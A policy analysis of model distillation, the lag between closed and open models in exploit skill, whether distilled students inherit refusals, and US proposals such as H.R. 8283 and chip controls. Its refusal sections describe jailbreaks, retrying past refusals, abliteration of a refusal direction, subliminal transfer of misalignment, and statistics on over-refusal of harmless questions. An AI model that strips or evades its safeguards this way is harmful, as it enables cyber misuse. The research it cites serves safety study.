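The strictest way to limit access is to give the most capable model only to selected organisations. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 is public and has broader classifiers, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

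Vetting also introduces weaknesses. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key for Mythos Preview, and access remained possible for about two weeks. Anthropic shut it off within 90 minutes of finding out. Nothing suggests that the contractors collected training data, but two weeks would have been plenty of time to collect a few hundred solved exploits.

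The cyber lag is a rough measure of how much this policy achieves. Outside developers had no authorised way to train on Mythos Preview, yet GLM-5.3 roughly matched its exploit skill in about five months, no longer than open models had taken to match earlier closed models. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.5 and later Fable 5 were on public sale during those months. Restricting the strongest model didn't visibly lengthen the lag while other capable teachers were available, though open models might have caught up sooner without the restrictions.

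Vetted access also leaves out many defenders. A small software company or a volunteer who maintains a widely used library may need the strongest model as much as a large firm that gets an invitation. And as developers close the other routes, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. Anthropic acknowledges this risk in its report and says that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet keep out the most sophisticated state attackers. Anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model, without the classifiers that protect Fable 5.

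## Whether student models inherit refusals: GLM-5.2 and controlled experiments

Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would get its refusal training but not its system-level safeguards, which run outside the model. A student model starts with neither, and it can't learn system-level safeguards from its teacher's text. It can learn to refuse if its training data includes enough refusals, because these are ordinary replies. Its developer can also add refusal training.

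Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the models they copy. If so, distillation would not only shorten the cyber lag but also make it more dangerous, because the student models would have the copied skill with fewer safeguards.

### What GLM and DeepSeek models refuse

The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive-cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either medicine or weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

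CAISI got a more mixed result. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 single-message requests for help with such things as planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and evading defences, all of which stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It also refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused on 10 ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 messages each.

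The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 responds to a stated bad purpose rather than to the activity itself. An attacker can leave out the purpose. Refusing all exploit work would also turn away defenders, who write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious.

In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with their classifiers on, and GLM-5.2 as it would run on a user's own hardware. That is a fair comparison of what an attacker can get, but not of refusal training. CAISI's capability tests come closer to comparing refusal training, because CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards and left their refusal training in place. Opus 4.8 still scored 38.1% on ExploitBench, and both it and GPT-5.5 did much better than GLM-5.2. Refusal training evidently didn't keep these models from making progress on exploits, so most of the public versions'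 protection against such work probably comes from the classifiers. A student that inherited all of Claude's refusal training might therefore still agree to write exploits.

DeepSeek's models have also rarely refused. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times. If each attempt is independent, a model that refuses 30% of the time would refuse five times in a row 0.2% of the time.

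In September 2025 the American centre tested earlier DeepSeek models with openly malicious requests. With a common jailbreak, the May 2025 version of R1 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

These results don't isolate the effect of distillation, because it is disputed whether these models were distilled. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at Graphistry raised the possibility that Z.ai had illegally distilled GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to make GLM-5.2. Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. US officials have accused both Z.ai and DeepSeek of distilling closed models. Even if they are right about both companies, GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek's R1 had, so a distilled model's refusals must depend heavily on something besides distillation. Kimi K3, which officials also say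 was distilled, attempted the attacks in its tests too, but so did gpt-oss, which OpenAI built itself and which never refused the company's hacking exercises.

That something else is probably Z.ai's own safety work. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company said it had added systems to GLM-5.3 to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights. That training seems to have been weak, since Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

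### Refusals in R1's students

R1's six students are better evidence, because DeepSeek described their training data. DeepSeek generated that data before R1's final round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless answers, so the students couldn't have inherited any refusals R1 learned in that round. They could still have learned some refusals from the general examples.

Five of the six students began as base models, which had not been trained to refuse. The 70B Llama student began as a chat model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, so it shows how distillation affects existing refusals. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) found the distilled 70B model less safe than the chat model DeepSeek started from. Fine-tuning on other text often makes chat models less safe too. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that even harmless instruction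 data can weaken a chat model's refusals, though harmful examples weaken them far more.

The smaller students do refuse some requests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied the 8B Llama student and found that its refusals were shallow, in that the outcome depended on the opening sentence of its reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, the decision developed gradually over the whole trace. The researchers suggest that a student trained to imitate traces may learn "the form of deliberation without its full function". They haven't shown that distillation is the cause, since the two models differ in many other ways.

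*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. It finds that, on average, refusals increase in some cases where refusing helps and in some where it doesn't.

| Behaviour | Instruction-tuned models | Distilled reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless moral questions | 0.52% | 32.00% |
| Leak private data when attacked, with no examples in the prompt | 86.30% | 81.47% |
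| Leak private data after three examples of protecting it | 22.36% | 5.12% |
| Leak private data after three examples of leaking it | 96.53% | 49.70% |

The distilled models were about 60 times as likely to refuse a harmless moral question, but also much better at protecting private data. They refused only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, where declining to answer would often have been right. A student can refuse more often than an ordinary model and still be worse at judging which requests to refuse, which a count of refusals would not show.

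### Putting refusals into the training data

Experiments show that a student model can learn refusals from text quite easily when researchers deliberately include safe replies. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Federico Bianchi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's early Llama models on ordinary instructions and found that the models also followed harmful ones. Adding a few hundred safe replies written by GPT-3.5, about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer. With too many safe replies, the models began to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

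Reasoning models may lose more of their skill when they are trained to refuse. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that one of R1's students gained 25.3% in safety from training on safety data generated by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. But in every such pairing of similarly sized models that the researchers tried, the student became worse at reasoning. They prefer to add a refusal instruction to each harmful prompt and train the model on its own replies, which leaves its reasoning skill intact. A developer who wants a distilled model to refuse thus doesn't need the closed teacher's refusals.

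Safety can also pass to a student through on-policy distillation. In one experiment in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), the teacher is SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its initial training, and the student is a 3B Llama model. To protect the student's ordinary skills, the training combines two losses:

$$L = \alpha \, L_{\text{safety}} + (1 - \alpha) \, L_{\text{utility}}$$

Of the settings tested, $\alpha = 0.7$ gave the safest student. Setting $\alpha = 1$, which removes the second term, lowered the score for ordinary skills from 51.10% to 47.35% and raised the study's measure of successful attacks from 9.87% to 13.49%. Putting more weight on the teacher's safety signal therefore did not always make the student safer or better at ordinary skills.

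A student model can learn safer behaviour from a teacher without copying its excessive refusals. *SafeSteer* (2026) used teachers steered to refuse nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless instructions. The students became safer but did not start refusing the harmless instructions. This method is also on-policy distillation, so someone distilling Claude or GPT through an API generally can't use it.

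### Traits that pass through unrelated text

All these students saw examples of safe behaviour. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can also pass through text with no visible connection to it. They instructed a GPT-4.1 nano model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed any text that wasn't a plain list and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named owls 12% of the time before the fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

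Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student in this way. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-4.1 teacher to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They collected lists of numbers from the teacher and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to open questions almost 10% of the time, whereas the original model gave none.

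The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose both start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's special training moves it by a small amount $\delta$. Let $J$ describe how small changes in the weights change the model's output for some input. The teacher's output then differs from the original by about $J\delta$. If the student takes a small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

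$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, J^{\top} J \, \delta$$

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\delta^{\top} \Delta\theta = \eta \, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, whatever the input, so imitating the teacher's number lists can pull the student towards the teacher's weights as a whole, including the part of $\delta$ that made the teacher favour owls. This argument doesn't apply to a student with a different base, because its $J$ is different.

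Claude, GLM and DeepSeek's models presumably have different base models, so GLM-5.2 is unlikely to have picked up Claude's caution from ordinary code in this way. The effect is more plausible when one company merges several specialist models built on the same base, or among the many open models that start from the same Qwen base.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) suggests that refusals are also harder to pass on than general tastes. Teacher models learned almost perfectly to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' sampled text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' token probabilities inherited considerably more. Behaviour related to benchmarks, by contrast, passed to students even through lists of numbers.

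Refusal is conditional in a similar way, since a model should answer nearly everything and decline a few kinds of request. If the training prompts seldom include those kinds, the sampled text contains almost no evidence of how the teacher would respond to them. An ordinary refusal is less extreme than one with a secret trigger, because a student can learn it from many different dangerous prompts. But the result suggests that a student trained only on text from an API is unlikely to inherit refusals by accident.

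Larger datasets might make students more likely to accidentally inherit a teacher's traits, whether good or bad. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) argues this for hidden traits in students trained on numbers. The researchers tested for the traits by asking the students 300 unrelated questions and having three language models and five people judge whether the answers were unsafe.

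Refusals may not last through repeated distillation either. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) models this process with mathematics from statistical physics. In its theory, each new teacher reinforces its student's ability to recognise dangerous requests, while the student's limited capacity weakens it. Depending on which effect is stronger, the ability disappears over the generations, stays stable, or survives only if it starts above a threshold. This result is theoretical, but researchers could test it on open models with published training data.

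### When to expect inheritance

For a student whose base differs from its teacher's, the main question is how many refusals remain in the data. If a distiller sends $N$ prompts, a share $h$ of them ask for something dangerous, the teacher refuses a share $r$ of those, and the distiller keeps a share $k$ of the refusals, the training set contains

$$N_{\text{refusals}} = N \, h \, r \, k$$

examples. Suppose a distiller sends a million prompts, of which 0.5% are dangerous, and the teacher refuses 80% of those. That gives 4,000 refusals, perhaps enough to teach the habit if the distiller keeps them all. Keeping 5% would leave 200.

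In practice $h$ and $k$ are probably both small. The campaigns against Claude mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, where Claude rarely has reason to refuse. Many developers also keep only the attempts that pass a test suite. Refusals fail these tests, so the filter removes them all, even if the developer isn't trying to make the student less safe. The OpenThoughts experiments suggest that skipping this filter may be reasonable, and a developer who did so would keep more refusals.

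System-level safeguards add few refusals to a student's training data. If a classifier blocks a request and the API returns an error, the student has no reply to learn from. If another model answers instead, as Opus 4.8 does when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the student can learn only from that model's behaviour.

Developers can also collect refusals on purpose. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek was distilling a kind of safety training based on the Chinese government's concerns rather than Anthropic's.

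### How well Anthropic's claim holds up

In February Anthropic wrote that distilled models are unlikely to retain the safeguards. That is a reasonable prediction about companies that copy coding work, although the post offers no test of it. In September Anthropic wrote more flatly that Claude's robust safeguards "do not transfer" when an unauthorised laboratory distils the model. That is true by definition for classifiers and monitoring, but too strong for refusal training, because the student models in Bianchi and colleagues' study learned to refuse from a closed model's text.

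Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) mainly reports a cut of around 90% to 99% in the data distillers harvest. It also has the most careful wording on this question, saying that developers can copy frontier skills without creating "proportionally robust safeguards". This puts the responsibility on the developer who trains the student, which fits the evidence best.

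It also makes the problem less specific to distillation. A company that reached the same skill through reinforcement learning alone would also lack Anthropic's classifiers and have to do its own refusal training. Distillation could still make things worse by letting a company acquire dangerous skill before it has the staff and methods to control it. That is plausible, but comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.7 can't show it. A proper test would be to train copies of one base model to the same level of hacking skill, some by distillation and some by reinforcement learning, and then compare their refusals before and after the same safety training.

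### Refusals in weights that anyone can change

Suppose a student did inherit every one of Claude's refusals. Once its weights were public, an attacker could remove them. One common method, which CAISI mentions, is abliteration. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran harmful and harmless prompts through 13 open chat models and compared the models' internal activations, the lists of numbers that they compute on the way to each token. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $\hat r$, scaled to length 1. Subtracting that direction from every activation $x$,

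$$x' = x - (\hat r^{\top} x)\, \hat r$$

largely stopped the models from refusing and had little effect on their other abilities. An attacker can build the subtraction into the weights, which requires no further training.

Removing a single direction to suppress refusals may work a little less well on reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that a single direction captures their refusals less cleanly, and that removing it made the models comply more with harmful requests but also noticeably damaged their general abilities. An attacker who needs a model for a long, difficult intrusion might care about that loss. Attackers can also fine-tune a model on a small set of compliant answers. Only one skilled person has to modify the model, because everyone else can download the modified copy.

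Attackers often need neither method. CAISI describes its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse because it tested only prompting, which was already enough for exploit development. Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that work on many kinds of harmful request. But the developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for every user at once, while the developer of an open model can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

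Inherited refusals may still stop people who wouldn't bother to modify a model, and they protect services that run open models for the public. These services can also add system-level safeguards such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from Mistral that screens text and images. An attacker with a private copy of the model would leave the classifier out. The refusals would delay that attacker by at most the time it takes to remove them, which is very little compared with a cyber lag of several months.

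## United States proposals to restrict distillation by Chinese developers

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so a government that wants a longer cyber lag has to act while an open developer is still collecting a closed model's outputs or training on them. In 2026 American officials and members of Congress proposed several ways to do this. Under the most developed proposal, House bill H.R. 8283, the government would name foreign companies that distil closed American models without permission, and could sanction them. Other proposals rely on voluntary guidance, shared intelligence or export controls.

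Measures against distillation can lengthen the lag by at most the amount that distillation now shortens it. That could be several months, based on Epoch AI's rough estimate of how much computing distillation saves. Lambert would put the figure lower.

### Why existing law fits poorly

The terms of service for closed models already forbid competitors to train on the models' outputs, so a distiller who agreed to them has broken a contract. To win damages, the developer would have to prove who was behind thousands of accounts opened under false names. It would then have to collect from a company whose staff and money are mostly in China, where courts rarely enforce American judgments. Someone who trains a model late in a distillation cascade, using only the outputs of other distilled models, never agreed to the terms.

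The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer system without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to access information don't break this law just by doing so for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers is in a similar position. The Act is a better fit for distillers who use stolen API keys or return under a false name after a ban.

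Trade secret law is hard to apply for a different reason, which is that a distiller never sees a closed model's secret weights, only the answers that the developer sells. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. Developers would have a stronger claim over reasoning traces, which they take trouble to hide. The volume of copying might also help their case. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy a large part of a database could be improper even though anyone could look up single entries for free. The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) relays the White House's view that neither the computer fraud law nor the trade secrets law is adequate against large-scale extraction.

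Copyright offers even less, because American law protects only works with a human author, and text that a model writes by itself has none. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights in an answer to the customer. Copyright protects wording rather than methods, which are most of what a student model learns. The developers also have reason to avoid a copyright argument, since news organisations and artists are suing them for training on works without permission. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, describes the question of who owns the data in AI systems as fraught.

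### What H.R. 8283 would do

The bill's short title is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026. Its official title gives the aim as preventing foreign adversaries from threatening national security by "extracting key technical features" of closed American models. In the version introduced in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a "model extraction attack" is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

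1. It gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
2. It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
3. It breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume and coordination of the queries, their focus on particular skills, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic published this kind of evidence about MiniMax. The government would therefore not have to prove that the text entered a training set, which it can't do from account logs. The word "improve" also covers a developer that uses a closed model only to grade answers or filter data, as DeepSeek allegedly did.

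The definition covers only the distillation of closed models, so it excludes developers who distil an open-weight model that was itself distilled from a closed one. It may also exclude companies that buy other people's conversations with Claude, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, because the buyer sends no queries.

The penalties include placement on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send American goods, software or technology to foreign parties on the list. The penalties also include blocking sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for most American sanctions.

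| Tool | Whom it covers | Timing | Possible effect on distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment and report to Congress | Foreign attackers and foreign sellers of accounts | Assessment within 180 days of enactment, report within 210, then yearly updates for three years | None directly, but supplies evidence for penalties |
| Confidential reporting channel and published best practices | Owners of closed models | Best practices within 210 days | Helps cut off access |
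| Public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" | Those who conducted or directed attacks in the past year | Online for up to five years | Deters companies that care about their reputation |
| Vote on adding companies to the Entity List | Attackers and account sellers active after the first assessment, and their majority-owned affiliates | Within 210 days | Raises the cost of computing and may deter |
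| Blocking sanctions | Any attacker or account seller the government has identified | Whenever the President chooses | Freezes property within American reach and bans dealings, so may deter or only punish |

The bill treats foreign proxy services as offenders in their own right if they knowingly sell accounts that bypass a developer's regional ban. It exempts services that only disguise a user's location so that people can speak freely online.

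Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill with John Moolenaar on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April and agreed to send it to the full House, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026), Huizenga proposed moving the assessment and the public list from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which already runs the Entity List.

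In June, Huizenga tried to attach the bill, with that change, to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The attempt seems to have failed, at least in the House, since the Huizenga amendment listed for the floor debate in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* concerns missile technology for Britain and Australia. The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it.

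### Penalties that come after the weights

The bill's schedule is slow compared with the cyber lag. If the bill had become law on 31 December 2026, the first assessment would be due on 29 June 2027 and the Entity List vote on 29 July, 210 days after enactment. That is about 7 months, the top of AISI's range for the lag. An open developer could collect text from a new closed model, train on it and publish the weights before the committee of officials had voted on any developer.

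The vote would also cover very little conduct, because it applies only to attacks after the first assessment is complete. If the assessment took the full 180 days, only the following 30 days would count. Nothing that Anthropic or OpenAI reported in 2026 would be eligible. Blocking sanctions could cover those earlier campaigns, because they apply to anyone named in the first assessment. The harsher penalty would therefore cover earlier conduct than the milder one, which may be a drafting accident. Commerce can add companies to the Entity List under its existing powers, and Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* urges the government not to wait for the bill.

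The budget office expects the bill to lead to more refusals of export licences but to penalties for "very few additional people and entities". It estimates that the extra work would require the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million up to 2031. Even a few penalties could matter, since US agencies have accused only six Chinese developers by name in their joint advisory. The estimate covers the federal budget and doesn't address whether the threat of penalties would change what those six do.

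### Whether sanctions would deter

Supporters accept that the penalties come late and rely on the threat of them to deter laboratories. Just Security argues that Chinese laboratories gain a great deal from distillation and risk almost nothing, and that technical defences alone can't change this. It approves of leaving blocking sanctions to the President's discretion. A threat that the government can postpone or withdraw gives a laboratory a reason to stop, whereas an automatic penalty leaves nothing to bargain over. This works only if laboratories believe that the sanctions might be imposed, and the same article concedes that sceptics can point to a long history of disappointing American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property.

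Penalties became a more immediate issue after the White House accused Moonshot in July. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) says that the release of Kimi K3 squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. Hansen wants the government to pursue Entity List sanctions against the laboratories implicated in distillation. The Just Security article had proposed the same first step in March, before K3 existed, in response to campaigns by Moonshot and other laboratories.

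One developer accused of distillation, Z.ai, is already on the Entity List. The Commerce Department added it in January 2025, when it was usually called Zhipu, for reasons unrelated to distillation. Z.ai has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Anthropic alleges that it was still distilling Claude in June 2026. The listing may have slowed the company by making chips harder to get. If Anthropic is right, the listing didn't stop Z.ai from distilling, and listing it again would add no new penalty.

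A listing also does little to cut off access to teacher models, because Commerce has generally treated the use of software over the internet as a service, not an export. Distillers already get around the regional bans set by those models' developers, and they could do so whether or not they are listed.

Blocking sanctions are a bigger threat because they affect payments, hosting and licences. Alibaba, which has shareholders and cloud customers around the world, would have much more to lose than a young company like Moonshot. But the cyber lag depends on the first open developer to match a closed model. Suppose that six developers could each do so in five months with distillation and seven months without, and that each has a 70% chance of giving up distillation because of sanctions. If they decide independently, the chance that all six give it up is $0.7^6$, or about 12%. In the other 88%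 of cases, at least one continues and the lag stays at five months. On average, the sanctions lengthen the lag by about a week. The chance that all six stop is higher if sanctioning one company deters the others, as supporters hope.

Sanctions could make releasing open weights more attractive to a Chinese developer, because a blocked company can't sell access to Americans but can still publish its model for anyone to download. Law-abiding American companies would worry about dealing with a sanctioned company, but the attackers who matter for the cyber lag would not. Just Security warns of "hard questions" for American companies with products built on Chinese open-weight models, and of screening duties for cloud providers. For example, Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 in training Inkling, and would presumably want to know whether it could do so again.

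China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, which could add to the drawbacks of restricting distillation. The ministry complains that companies in both countries distil, and H.R. 8283 gives that complaint some support because it applies only to foreigners. An American company that trained on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms would risk a lawsuit but none of the bill's penalties.

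### A definition that rests on terms of service

Critics of the bill object most to its third condition, which makes breaching a private company's terms grounds for federal sanctions. 何 reports that terms differ between companies and can change often, so the definition of the offence would be unclear and would change whenever a company revised its terms.

The definition of an "entity of concern" makes the problem worse because it covers any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack, as well as companies from China and Russia. A doctoral student in Zurich who fine-tunes a small model on a few hundred of Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, would meet the definition. The government is unlikely to freeze the student's bank account, since the sanctions are optional. But it would have to determine which entities of concern had carried out attacks, and the bill sets no minimum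 size.

Terms of service have already led Zhuo and colleagues to avoid closed models as teachers for their hacking exercises. A law that deterred more researchers like them would do some harm to science without lengthening the cyber lag, because attackers can use open-weight teachers.

The critics cited by 何 would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would explicitly protect open-source development and safety research. This definition would exclude the student but still cover the campaigns Anthropic has described, which used thousands of false accounts. It would be harder to apply to a company that collected text through a reseller's genuine accounts.

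They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against everyone on the attackers list. The bill currently bars officials from disclosing a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission, so a listed company might never learn the evidence against it. The errors in September's joint advisory are a reason to take this concern seriously, because similar mistakes would do more harm on a list that can lead to sanctions.

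Just Security acknowledges that the public record doesn't yet show how much any one laboratory depends on distillation, and expects the assessment and the government's reports to provide that evidence. The bill doesn't clearly require this. It calls for information on the attackers' methods, the number of attempts, and the economic and security consequences, but not for an estimate of how much of a model's skill came from the model it was distilled from. An agency could therefore cover every required item without establishing how many months distillation removes from the cyber lag.

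The bill describes distillation within a model owner's terms as "a legitimate research method", and the administration's September advisory also accepts the technique. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open-weight models. Congress has also advanced legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

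There are good commercial and strategic reasons for that policy, but it can shorten the cyber lag. A strong American open model would end the lag just as a Chinese one would, and Chinese developers could lawfully learn from it.

### NSTM-4 and voluntary guidance

On 23 April, the day after the committee vote, the White House science office issued memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. He committed the administration to telling American companies about the campaigns and who runs them, helping the companies coordinate,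 developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

Kratsios also wrote that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, in a passage quoted by ASIS, a professional association for security managers. This describes the process poorly, since a student model starts without its teacher's safeguards. His warning that distilled models may appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks is more plausible, and would fit Kimi K3's uneven results if Moonshot did use distillation to train it.

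The first three commitments could affect the lag sooner than sanctions would, because they help developers notice distillers who are still collecting model outputs. According to Just Security, American developers share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to share. The Law Reform Institute, the article author's organisation, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a statement like the one they issued in 2014, which assured companies that antitrust law was no obstacle to sharing information about cyber threats. Congress wrote that assurance into law a year later. The agencies could issue a similar statement on distillation at almost no cost and without a vote in Congress.

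The fourth commitment is vague. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from a think tank that favours stronger action, calls for specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. The known follow-up so far has been mostly diplomatic. The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that a later presidential memorandum on military AI, NSPM-11, directs defence officials to work with "willing" companies to protect frontier models from theft and replication.

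The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill from October, also takes a voluntary approach. Sponsored by Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, it would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on, a problem that H.R. 8283 handles badly.

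Large developers such as Anthropic already have strong reasons to stop distillers and probably know more about how to do so than NIST does. Guidance could matter more for developers with weaker safeguards, like the one Z.ai allegedly turned to after failing with Claude, but under a voluntary scheme they can decline it.

Whitesides supports the bill, arguing that each month of keeping American progress from adversaries is a month in which to build safeguards. Harrigan thinks China has chosen to stay 6 to 12 months behind and copy American work for 5 to 10% of the cost, ready to overtake if the American industry falters. The gap in spending is real, but chip controls may explain part of it, so it isn't necessarily a choice.

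The bill would also set up a round table of government and industry to write voluntary standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure. This could help defenders get more done in the months they have, even if distillation turned out to matter little, but it wouldn't lengthen the lag.

### Licences for models and chips

The government can also control the export of closed models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule would have done little about distillation, in which the weights never leave the developer's servers.

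When the government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, distillers lost access to it for 19 days, but so did every software company that was using it to find flaws. If open developers fell 19 days further behind as a result, defenders gained that time but spent it without the best tool for finding flaws. A permanent licence requirement for foreign customers would be less drastic, but it would have the same weakness as Anthropic's regional ban, because a distiller posing convincingly as an American customer wouldn't apply for a licence.

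Others would rather restrict chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, treats the two as connected and calls distillation a loophole through which China gets round the chip controls. A simple model shows how they compare. Let $C$ be an open developer's computing and $d$ the factor by which distillation multiplies what that computing achieves. If closed developers' effective computing grows by a factor of $g$ each year, then measures that lower $C$ to $C'$ and $d$ to $d'$ lengthen the lag by

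$$\Delta L = 12 \times \frac{\log (C/C') + \log (d/d')}{\log g}$$

months. Suppose that $g$ is 10 and that distillation is worth a factor of 3. Ending distillation altogether would add 5.7 months, as much as taking away two-thirds of the developer's computing. A law that only made distillation harder, so that it was worth a factor of 2.5, would add about one month. Cutting computing by a sixth would do the same.

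The figures are assumptions, but they suggest that moderate chip controls could match a fairly successful law against distillation. Chips are also easier to control, because they are physical objects and only a few companies make the advanced ones, while model output can be collected through any account. A chip shortage also limits reinforcement learning. Enforcement is imperfect, however, if Kratsios is right about Moonshot's use of Nvidia chips in Thailand. Tighter controls would take time to lengthen the lag, because Chinese developers would keep the chips they already have.
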